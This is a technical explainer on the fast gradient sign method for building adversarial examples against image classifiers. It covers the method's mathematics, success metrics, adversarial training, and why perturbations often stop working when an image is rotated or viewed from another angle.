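# The fast gradient method and why its adversarial examples weaken under rotation and viewpoint change

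## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and camera pose

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, the alteration is a pattern of small pixel changes called a perturbation. The fast gradient method is a quick way to compute a perturbation. It calculates once, from a single view of the object, whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, then changes all the pixels in one step. Many adversarial examples stop working when the picture is rotated or the viewpoint changes, though the share that do varies widely between attacks.

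labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) shows a photograph of a tabby cat altered so that Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled it guacamole. After a slight rotation, the classifier labelled the altered photograph a tabby cat again. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives code for a similar example, in which no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255 and a rotation of 22.5 degrees removed the guacamole label. In OpenAI's *Robust Adversarial Inputs*, another altered cat photograph was classified as a desktop computer. Enlarging it by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label, though this shifts the edges of an image 299 pixels wide by only about a third of a pixel.

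Athalye's code made the cat image by taking a hundred small steps towards one chosen wrong label. The fast gradient method instead takes a single large step without targeting a particular label, so the cat example doesn't show whether images made that way are equally fragile.

### From pixels to a gradient

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 268,203 numbers. In an ordinary image file, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide these values by 255 first, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 2/255, or about 0.008.

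The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that training has fixed, and puts out one score per category. There are a thousand categories in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of the experiments use. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's answer, or top-1 label, is the category with the highest probability. A more lenient test, top-5, counts the classifier as correct if the true category is among the five most probable. The top-1 label's probability need not be high. In an example from *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), a classifier labeled an altered picture of a dog "tennis ball" with 75.65% probability. After the picture was rotated by one degree, the classifier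 labeled it "Labrador retriever" with only 45.20% probability.

The loss is a single number for how badly the classifier does on a picture x whose true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a photograph of a robin that a classifier labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. The loss at that confidence is about 0.018, compared with 4.6 at 1% confidence. A fast gradient perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 made the classifier mislabel the photograph.

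During training, engineers adjust the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore omit the weights from their notation for the loss in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓJ. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient used in training, can also compute this one.

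For a small perturbation δ, the gradient predicts the new loss:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The last term is an inner product, which multiplies each pixel change by its slope and adds up all 268,203 results. It measures how well the perturbation aligns with the gradient. Each contribution may be tiny, but if they all have the same sign, the sum can be large. Pose matters because each slope is specific to one place in one particular picture.

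### Limits, goals and access

An attacker who could change the pixels without limit could replace the whole image, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation δ at a budget, ε, and measure it with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write both as p-norms.

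The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing every value of an Inception v3 input by 2 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity size of 2 and an L2 size of about 1,036. Changing only one value by 200 gives a size of 200 under both norms. The second perturbation is a hundred times larger than the first under L-infinity but about a fifth of its size under L2. The fast gradient sign method, the best-known form of the fast gradient method, uses an L-infinity limit and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed.

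Neither norm measures how coarse a pattern is. A checkerboard of single-pixel squares can have the same size under both norms as one with squares twenty pixels wide, but a slight blur removes the first and barely changes the second.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, write this as maximising the loss J(x′, y) over all altered pictures x′ within the budget. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of one chosen label. The untargeted goal can be rather easy to meet on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the classifier may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another. After the picture is rotated, an untargeted example still succeeds if the classifier gives any of the 999 wrong labels, but a targeted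 example needs the chosen one.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. Without that access, an attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack, or estimate the gradient by sending the target many queries. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested transfer among six small classifiers of handwritten digits. Perturbations made for one classifier caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others. On ImageNet, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used perturbations that were at most slightly visible. Top-5 accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% on the network they targeted, and to between 40%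 and 60% on other networks. A perturbation that must survive changes of both model and pose can fail because of either one, so white-box and transfer results should be reported separately.

### What "rotation" can mean

Papers and news reports use "rotation" and "viewpoint" for different operations. The simplest is in-plane rotation, in which software turns an image about its centre by an angle θ, without using a camera. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ). Everything in the picture keeps its shape and stays visible, except for corners that the frame cuts off. The software must calculate new pixel values because the turned pixel grid doesn't line up with the original.

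When a camera moves to one side of a flat print, the print narrows in the image and its far edge shrinks relative to its near edge. The whole printed surface is still in view, but different parts of the perturbation appear at different scales. The printer, the lighting and the sensor also add errors. For small movements at a long distance, Xiang and colleagues approximate the change by a shift, an in-plane rotation and a uniform rescaling, and ignore shear. This approximation is reasonable for a distant sign seen nearly head-on but poor for one seen from the kerb.

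Moving the camera around a solid object brings some surfaces into view and hides others. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple rendering of a textured object as Mx + b, where x is the texture, b is the background and M is a matrix that depends on the pose. Each pixel of Mx is a weighted sum of texture pixels. A patch of texture that faces away from the camera has zero weight, so any perturbation on it has no effect on the view. Rotating an image file never hides the middle of the picture in this way, so a result about rotated files is weak evidence about solid objects such as turtles or cars.

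### Three ways to count

The attack success rate is the share of images that the attack makes the classifier mislabel or, for a targeted attack, label as the attacker's chosen class. The rate is more accurate if it includes only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, since otherwise the classifier's ordinary mistakes count as successes.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure what a transformation T, such as a rotation, does to attacks that had worked. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the classifier gives image X the label y, and 0 otherwise. With Xₖ for the k-th original image, X′ₖ for its altered version and yₖ for the true label, the rate is

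d = Σₖ C(Xₖ, yₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ, yₖ)] · C(T(X′ₖ), yₖ) / Σₖ C(Xₖ, yₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ, yₖ)]

The ratio is the fraction of successfully attacked images that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. An attack is successful if the classifier labeled the image correctly before it and incorrectly after it. If the transformation only changes one wrong label to another, the attack counts as having survived.

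Athalye and colleagues defined adversariality for one altered object, x′, seen in many poses. It is the probability that the classifier gives the object the attacker's chosen label, y_adv, after a transformation t drawn at random from a chosen distribution, written E[C(t(x′), y_adv)]. Any other wrong label counts as a failed attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs correctly, and a targeted attack then makes it mislabel 80 of them. Someone rotates all 100 altered photographs by the same angle. Of the 80, 32 return to the correct label, 40 get a wrong label that the attacker did not choose, and 8 get the label the attacker chose. Of the 20 that had resisted the attack, 5 now get a wrong label that the attacker did not choose.

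| Measure after the turn | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, any wrong label | 53 of 100 | 53% |
| Destruction rate | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Adversariality, averaged over the pictures at this one angle | 8 of 100 | 8% |

Depending on the measure, one author could report from the same pictures that the attack still fools the classifier more than half the time, and another that its effect has almost disappeared. The destruction rate can also make a weak attack look good. An attack that fools the classifier on only 10 pictures out of 100, and still fools it on all 10 after rotation, has a destruction rate of 0%. The choice of measure also affects results from real data. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. The classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, gave another wrong label to 16 and labelled 2 correctly, so the adversariality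 was 82% while the overall error rate was 98%.

Rotation alone can make a classifier mislabel a picture, as the 5 extra errors in the invented count illustrate. Athalye and colleagues applied random rotations, shifts, rescalings, and changes of brightness and noise to clean ImageNet pictures. Inception v3 classified 70.0% of the transformed pictures correctly on average, compared with its usual 78.0% on ImageNet. An attack success rate measured after rotation therefore means little without the corresponding rate for clean pictures rotated the same way.

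### From 2013 to the present

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013 and found them with a slow search for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method. Luo and colleagues found in 2015 that applying the classifier to a selected region of the picture removed most of the damage. They suggested that classifiers learn to tolerate shifting and rescaling of objects, but that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them from roughly straight ahead and found that many still worked. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples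 in Object Detection* that a moving camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and that their printed stop signs mostly failed to fool a detector under those conditions. They asked whether anyone could build an example that works for most views. About a week later, OpenAI published altered cat pictures that still fooled a classifier across scales and perspectives. Athalye and colleagues set out the general method, which optimises one perturbation for its average effect over many transformations.

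The field has since spread beyond single image files. Guo and colleagues divide it into attacks on pixels, attacks on physical objects, and attacks on the internal representations that a model computes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, lists patterns printed on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs, and patches disguised as road stains. Pose remains a practical problem. In their survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022, revised January 2026), Wei, Pu and colleagues note that patches generally work better as digital files than as physical objects, because imaging degrades the pattern. They also describe a simulated benchmark that tests up to 20 attacks against 48 object detectors under controlled physical conditions.

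The fast gradient sign method is still a standard test. *T-VSS* (2026) lists it among the attacks to which vision-language models are highly vulnerable. Researchers disagree about how much is left to learn from such small perturbations. Yan and Yin suggest that the valuable scientific problems in the area may be saturated. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that research has moved on to large language models, but they count robustness to norm-bounded perturbations among the "toy" problems that remain largely unsolved.

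## How the fast gradient method computes a perturbation

The fast gradient method uses the approximation above, in which a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ · g, where g is the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y). The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes this inner product without exceeding the budget ε. The best δ depends on which norm measures the perturbation's size.

### From the gradient to a perturbation

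Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel value can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can treat them one at a time. Where the slope gᵢ is positive, raising the value by ε adds ε|gᵢ| to the predicted loss. Where the slope is negative, lowering the value by ε adds the same amount. A smaller move always adds less, so the best perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

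Under an L2 limit, all the values share one budget, and a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ · g can't exceed ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when δ points the same way as g. The best perturbation is then

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

with a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reserve the name "fast gradient method" for this L2 version, although the name also serves for the whole family of one-step attacks.

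For a picture with only two pixel values and a loss gradient of (3, −4), an L-infinity budget of 1 gives the perturbation (1, −1) and a predicted rise in loss of 7. An L2 budget of 1 gives (0.6, −0.8) and a predicted rise of 5. The L-infinity perturbation has the larger predicted rise because its L2 size is larger, at 1.41. An L2 budget of 1.41 would give a predicted rise of 7.07.

Taking the sign discards the steepness of each slope, so a pixel in an empty patch of sky, where the slope may be close to zero, changes as much as a pixel on the animal's face. Luo and colleagues saw this effect in their pictures, where FGSM perturbations spread over the whole image, while those from the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues were concentrated on the object.

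The literature uses these names loosely. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a "fast gradient value" method that adds the raw gradient, without taking its sign or fixing its length, so some pixels can change a great deal. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) document a library of reference attacks in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, but their printed formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function, so anyone who copied it would run a different attack. They also recommend that researchers report the library version and every setting, since a badly implemented attack can make a model look robust.

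Pixel values have to stay in their valid range, so a program with a budget of 16 raises a value of 250 only to 255. The method is fast because it needs only one call to backpropagation.

### Why many tiny changes add up

If a picture has n values and the average size of the slopes is m, then Σᵢ |gᵢ| equals mn and the predicted rise in the loss is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues used this product to explain how changes too small to see can alter the answer. No single value changes by more than ε, whatever the size of the picture, but the total effect grows with the number of values. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values. If the average slope were only 0.00001 per level on the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 2 levels would add about 5.4 to the loss, enough to lower the probability of the true label from 98% to below 1%.

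A random pattern of +ε and −ε has the same L-infinity and L2 size as the FGSM pattern, but its contributions mostly cancel. They average to zero, and their typical total grows only with the square root of n. With 268,203 values, the FGSM pattern can have up to about 518 times the effect of a typical random pattern. Nearly all of its effect therefore comes from matching the sign of the gradient at each value.

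The growth with n depends on m staying the same. If a classifier accepts pictures with four times as many pixels but begins by averaging each block of four, there are four times as many slopes, each a quarter as steep, so the product mn doesn't change. A larger picture is easier to attack only if the classifier uses the extra detail.

The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A linear classifier receives ten numbers x, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products to get a score:

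x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)

w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

The score is −3. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts it into a probability of 0.047 for class 1, so the classifier assigns class 0 a probability of about 95%. If class 0 is correct, the gradient of the loss is w times a positive number, so it has the same signs as w. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM adds 0.5 · sign(w) to x. The first number in x, whose weight is −1, falls from 2 to 1.5, and the third, whose weight is 1, rises from 3 to 3.5. The other eight also move by 0.5, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

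Each of the ten products rises by 0.5, so the score rises by 5 to 2, and the probability of class 1 is now 0.88. The increase of 5 is εmn with ε = 0.5, m = 1 and n = 10. Because every weight here has the same size, the L2 method with a budget of 1.58 would produce the same perturbation.

Of the 1,024 ways to change ten numbers by +0.5 or −0.5 each, only 11 raise this score above zero: the perfect match and the ten patterns with one wrong sign. The match also depends on position, since shifting the pattern by one place would spoil most of it.

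The same post applied the idea to a linear classifier trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Adding a small fraction of the goldfish weights to a picture was enough to make the classifier label it a goldfish. The classifier's top-1 accuracy was only about 3.0%, but the result shows that the weakness doesn't require a deep network. A stronger penalty on large weights during training produced smoother weights that were harder to exploit, but reduced accuracy to 1.6%. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a class's score is that class's weights for every picture, whereas in a deep network it changes from picture to picture.

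### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Two of their results are for maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | Budget ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
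|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

They also trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the one in the ten-number example, to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for this classifier. The loss always rises as the linear score moves the wrong way, so no other perturbation within the L-infinity limit raises the loss more.

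These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 levels out of 255, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. Preprocessing had given the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that budget isn't on a scale from 0 to 1.

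Their best-known example used a much smaller change. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's scale, this corresponds to the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an ordinary Inception v3 had a top-1 error on ImageNet of about 22% on clean pictures and about 63% to 69% under FGSM with budgets between 2 and 32 levels.

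One remark in the 2014 paper is easy to misread in a discussion of camera angles. Goodfellow and colleagues found that "rotating x by a small angle in the direction of the gradient" also produced adversarial examples. Here x is the list of pixel values, which they treat as one long arrow in a space with n dimensions. Rotating it by an angle θ means computing

x′ = x cos θ + ‖x‖₂ u sin θ

where u is an arrow of length one along the part of the gradient perpendicular to x. The arrow keeps its length, and the pixel values change a little. Nothing in the picture turns, and no pixel moves to another place. The remark offers another way of building a perturbation and has no bearing on whether a perturbation survives when someone rotates the picture.

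### Targeted and repeated steps

To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for that label and steps downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target))

Kurakin and colleagues chose either a random target label or the one to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability. The least likely label is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for an image of a dog. The targeted formula also works without the true label.

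The other main extension is to take many small steps. In the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their paper on printed images, the attacker repeats

x_(N+1) = Clip(x_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_N, y)))

where Clip pulls any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of the original. They moved each value by one level per step (α = 1), with 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16. Every step needs a new gradient, so the cost grows in proportion. In return, the linear approximation has to hold only across one level at a time, after which the attacker measures the slopes afresh. A single FGSM step with a budget of 16 relies on slopes measured 16 levels away from where it ends.

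Projected gradient descent (PGD) is now the usual iterative attack. Papernot and colleagues describe it as essentially the same procedure restarted from many points within the budget. Researchers often add the number of steps to the name, as in PGD-10.

Dong and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step attacks on ImageNet. They computed each perturbation using Inception v3, then tested it on that network and three others. The table shows the share of images on which the untargeted attack succeeded.

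| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Repeating the step made the attack on Inception v3 succeed every time but weakened it against the other networks. Dong and colleagues explain this in terms borrowed from model fitting: a single step "underfits" the network under attack, and many steps overfit it. Their remedy, momentum, keeps a running total of past gradients, so that a slope found at only one point along the way has less influence:

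g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of g_(t+1). The constant μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep, and with μ = 0 the attack is the plain iterative one. Momentum raised transfer rates well above those of FGSM, and the method won both attack contests at the NIPS conference in 2017. These results don't show whether the perturbations survive rotation, though, and only separate measurements can determine whether repeated steps also make them less durable under rotation.

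Repeating the step doesn't always help this much. In ImageNet tests that Kurakin and colleagues ran with a budget of 16, one step towards the least likely label reduced an ordinary Inception v3's accuracy to 29.5%, and many steps towards the same label reduced it to 0.7%. But many untargeted steps reduced it only to 25.9%, hardly better than the single step. That result is hard to reconcile with the 100% success rate that Dong and colleagues report for almost the same procedure against the same type of network. Anyone claiming that iterative attacks are stronger should therefore specify the version and its settings.

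### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas a common guess when FGSM appeared was that they are extremely nonlinear. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make training easier, but linear behaviour also lets many small changes add up. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from a linear approximation works. They also increased ε gradually on a picture of a 4 and found that the score of each digit followed a few straight lines, and that the same wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. For contrast, they tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a stored pattern. FGSM caused an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

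From this they concluded more broadly that a perturbation's direction matters more than its starting point, so a perturbation should carry over from one clean picture to another. Luo and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet networks. If a network were linear everywhere, adding a perturbation to a picture would change the true category's score by the score the network gives the perturbation alone. Luo's team found that the two numbers were unrelated, although close to the original picture the score did change roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size.

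Luo and colleagues then split perturbations made for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, into the part on the object and the part on the background. The object part reduced accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation, while the background part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. They concluded that networks act linearly only for inputs close to the original picture, and only in regions with an object that the network recognises. They traced this to rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise output zero. A small perturbation leaves most of the active units active, so the response is linear, but a larger one switches more of them off, and its effect no longer grows in proportion to its size.

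Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) posed a stronger challenge to the linear explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of rectified linear units is made of many linear pieces that meet at kinks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to locate every kink along a straight line between two pictures, and they counted the pieces between an original picture and its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, whereas both pictures would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held in its strictest form. For ordinarily trained networks, the line crossed more pieces per unit of distance than a line in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36. The gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear, with up to five times fewer pieces.

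Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. They have refuted its strict form, but, as they acknowledge, Goodfellow and colleagues don't need the two pictures to share a piece. FGSM works if the gradients along the way keep a positive inner product with the perturbation, and a large change in the gradient doesn't show whether they do. Suppose the gradient starts at (1, 1) and becomes (4, 3). It has changed by about 255% of its original length, yet its inner product with the perturbation (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 7. A change of the same size in another direction could have made the product negative. The ratio also wasn't 1.36 for every line, and for a quarter of them it was 0.99 or less.

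The finding about robust networks weakens the linear explanation less than it seems to. In a linear model, FGSM changes the output by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights, so the effect depends on how steep the slopes are. A perfectly linear network with very shallow slopes would resist FGSM well, so the explanation has to include steepness as well as linearity.

The dispute doesn't change the formula. FGSM uses the gradient at the original picture, and the linear approximation is accurate for a small enough step, whatever the network does further away. But the dispute does affect how large a step is useful. If the approximation held from a budget of 2 up to a budget of 32, the added loss would grow sixteenfold, and the error rate could hardly stay between 63% and 69%. Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32, then fell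 slowly to almost zero at 128, by which point people couldn't recognise the pictures either. Beyond a few levels, a larger single step gains little until it starts to destroy the image. The dispute also affects whether we should expect a perturbation computed for one picture to work on a different one, such as the same picture rotated.

### Training and testing with FGSM today

Because FGSM takes little compute, researchers use it heavily in adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed pictures that are recomputed as training goes on. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with equal weight on the losses for clean and FGSM pictures, its error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

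Training on one-step attacks gave little protection against iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on one-step attacks aimed at the least likely label. At a budget of 16, its accuracy against that attack was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy against the iterative version was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7%. Networks trained on untargeted FGSM pictures classified FGSM pictures more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the one-step pattern, which depends on the true label, is so simple that a network can learn to infer the label from it. They call this label leaking and advise against testing robustness with any one-step attack that uses the true label.

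*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how a network trained on one-step adversarial examples can resist FGSM without becoming robust. The network can reach a low training loss by bending its loss so sharply around each picture that the linear approximation FGSM relies on is no longer accurate. The gradient then points in a harmless direction, so FGSM fails even though harmful perturbations still exist nearby.

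The failure can also happen suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, as *SORA* (2026) defines it, robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD drops to 0% within a few passes through the training data, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass. He then repeated the run with more frequent checks, comparing the direction of the FGSM step with that of a PGD perturbation. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 80% over the same batches, so the failure did not show in the usual training records.

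Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead likens it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern rather than to the picture. The cause remains unsettled, but several remedies work. Some start from a random point before taking the gradient step, some adapt the step size, and others penalise abrupt changes in the network's output. Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. Half of his CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it.

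Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods, most of them based on FGSM, using the same networks and settings. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training reached 37.3%, compared with 50.5% for the best version of PGD training. Three improved one-step methods came within about half a percentage point of the PGD result and took roughly 40% as long. Success on one dataset does not always carry over to another. On the harder CIFAR-100, NuAT, one of these three methods, reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

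Using one step also reduces robustness only slightly in pretrained models with newer architectures. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned two kinds of vision transformer, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Replacing a seven-step PGD attack with FGSM lowered robustness by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and by less than one point when the allowed perturbation was smaller.

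Researchers now usually test models with FGSM alongside stronger attacks. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) runs about a dozen evaluations of a vision transformer, including FGSM at a budget of 8/255. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) uses FGSM and PGD to test networks that classify brain scans. *AGFT* (2026) tests vision-language models with PGD and several attacks derived from FGSM, including the momentum version and others that use ideas from data augmentation.

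Recent networks still lose much of their accuracy to FGSM's single step, though far less than to PGD. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classified 80.0% of clean pictures correctly, 46.8% after FGSM and 5.1% after PGD. For ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the figures were 80.1%, 52.5% and 9.7%. FGSM had the smaller effect despite a larger perturbation budget. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios given for ViT-B/16, its typical pixel change was about fifteen times as large as PGD's.

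## What rotation does to a perturbation

The fast gradient method chooses a perturbation δ that lines up with the gradient of one particular picture. Rotation moves the perturbation and also changes the picture, and therefore the gradient. Write T for the operation that turns a picture by a fixed angle. Image software computes each pixel of the turned picture as a weighted average of original pixels, so T is linear, apart from rounding. Turning an adversarial example gives the same result as turning the clean picture x and the perturbation separately and then adding them:

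T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ

Before the turn, the perturbation raises the loss by about g(x) · δ, where g(x) is the gradient at the clean picture. After the turn, it raises the loss by about g(Tx) · Tδ. The attacker made the first product as large as the budget allowed, but did nothing to make the second one large. The share of the effect that remains is

R = [g(Tx) · Tδ] / [g(x) · δ]

The attack still works if the remaining rise in the loss is enough to give the turned object a wrong label. That depends on R, the budget, and how firmly the classifier recognises the turned object without any perturbation. If a perturbation is four times as large as it needs to be, and the linear approximation holds, the attack can lose up to three quarters of its effect and still succeed.

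### A classifier that ignored rotation

Rotation would not defeat the attack on a classifier whose labels never changed when a picture was rotated. The adversarial example x + δ is itself a picture, so such a classifier would give its rotated version the same wrong label. Coping well with rotated pictures therefore does not explain why rotation defeats the attack.

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) states this argument in a general form. If a classifier is fully invariant to T, meaning that T never changes its answer, then Tδ is an adversarial perturbation for Tx, with the same L-infinity size as δ. An attacker can therefore fool the classifier equally often on turned and upright pictures. The same conclusion follows from the gradient. If the loss at Tz equals the loss at z for every picture z, then the gradient turns with the picture, so g(Tx) · Tδ equals g(x)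 · δ and R is 1.

Kamath and colleagues describe the case where a classifier is invariant on most inputs, but not all, as more subtle. This is the case that matters in practice, because researchers measure invariance on ordinary photographs. A classifier could give the same answer before and after rotation for every photograph in the test set, yet change its answer when a perturbed photograph is rotated. Whenever rotation restores an adversarial example's correct label, the classifier has given different answers to an image and its rotated copy, so it isn't fully invariant. It still recognizes the object after rotation, but the perturbation no longer causes the error.

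Classifiers' tolerance for rotated objects has limits too. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) shows that small rotations and shifts alone can fool them. On CIFAR-10, Kamath and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on upright pictures. It classified 92.9% of upright test pictures correctly, but only 34.0% after random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. When trained on rotated pictures, it classified 85.0% of upright and 83.8% of rotated test pictures correctly. Small rotations do much less damage on ImageNet. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) reports that rotating clean ImageNet pictures by up to 10 degrees changed an ordinary ResNet-18's answer from right to wrong in 6.5% of trials.

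### Shifting the ten numbers

The linear classifier with ten inputs shows how quickly a small movement can destroy the match. Its clean score was −3, and FGSM with a budget of 0.5 added 5, which brought the score to 2 and changed the label. Now shift the perturbation one place to the right, with the last entry moving round to the front. In units of 0.5, the pattern was

(−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

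and becomes

(1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1)

Only two of the ten entries, the second and the eighth, still match the signs of the weights. The other eight lower the score instead of raising it, so the perturbation changes the score by (2 − 8) × 0.5 = −3. If the clean score stays at −3 and only the perturbation's contribution changes, the example represents a classifier that tolerates a shifted object.

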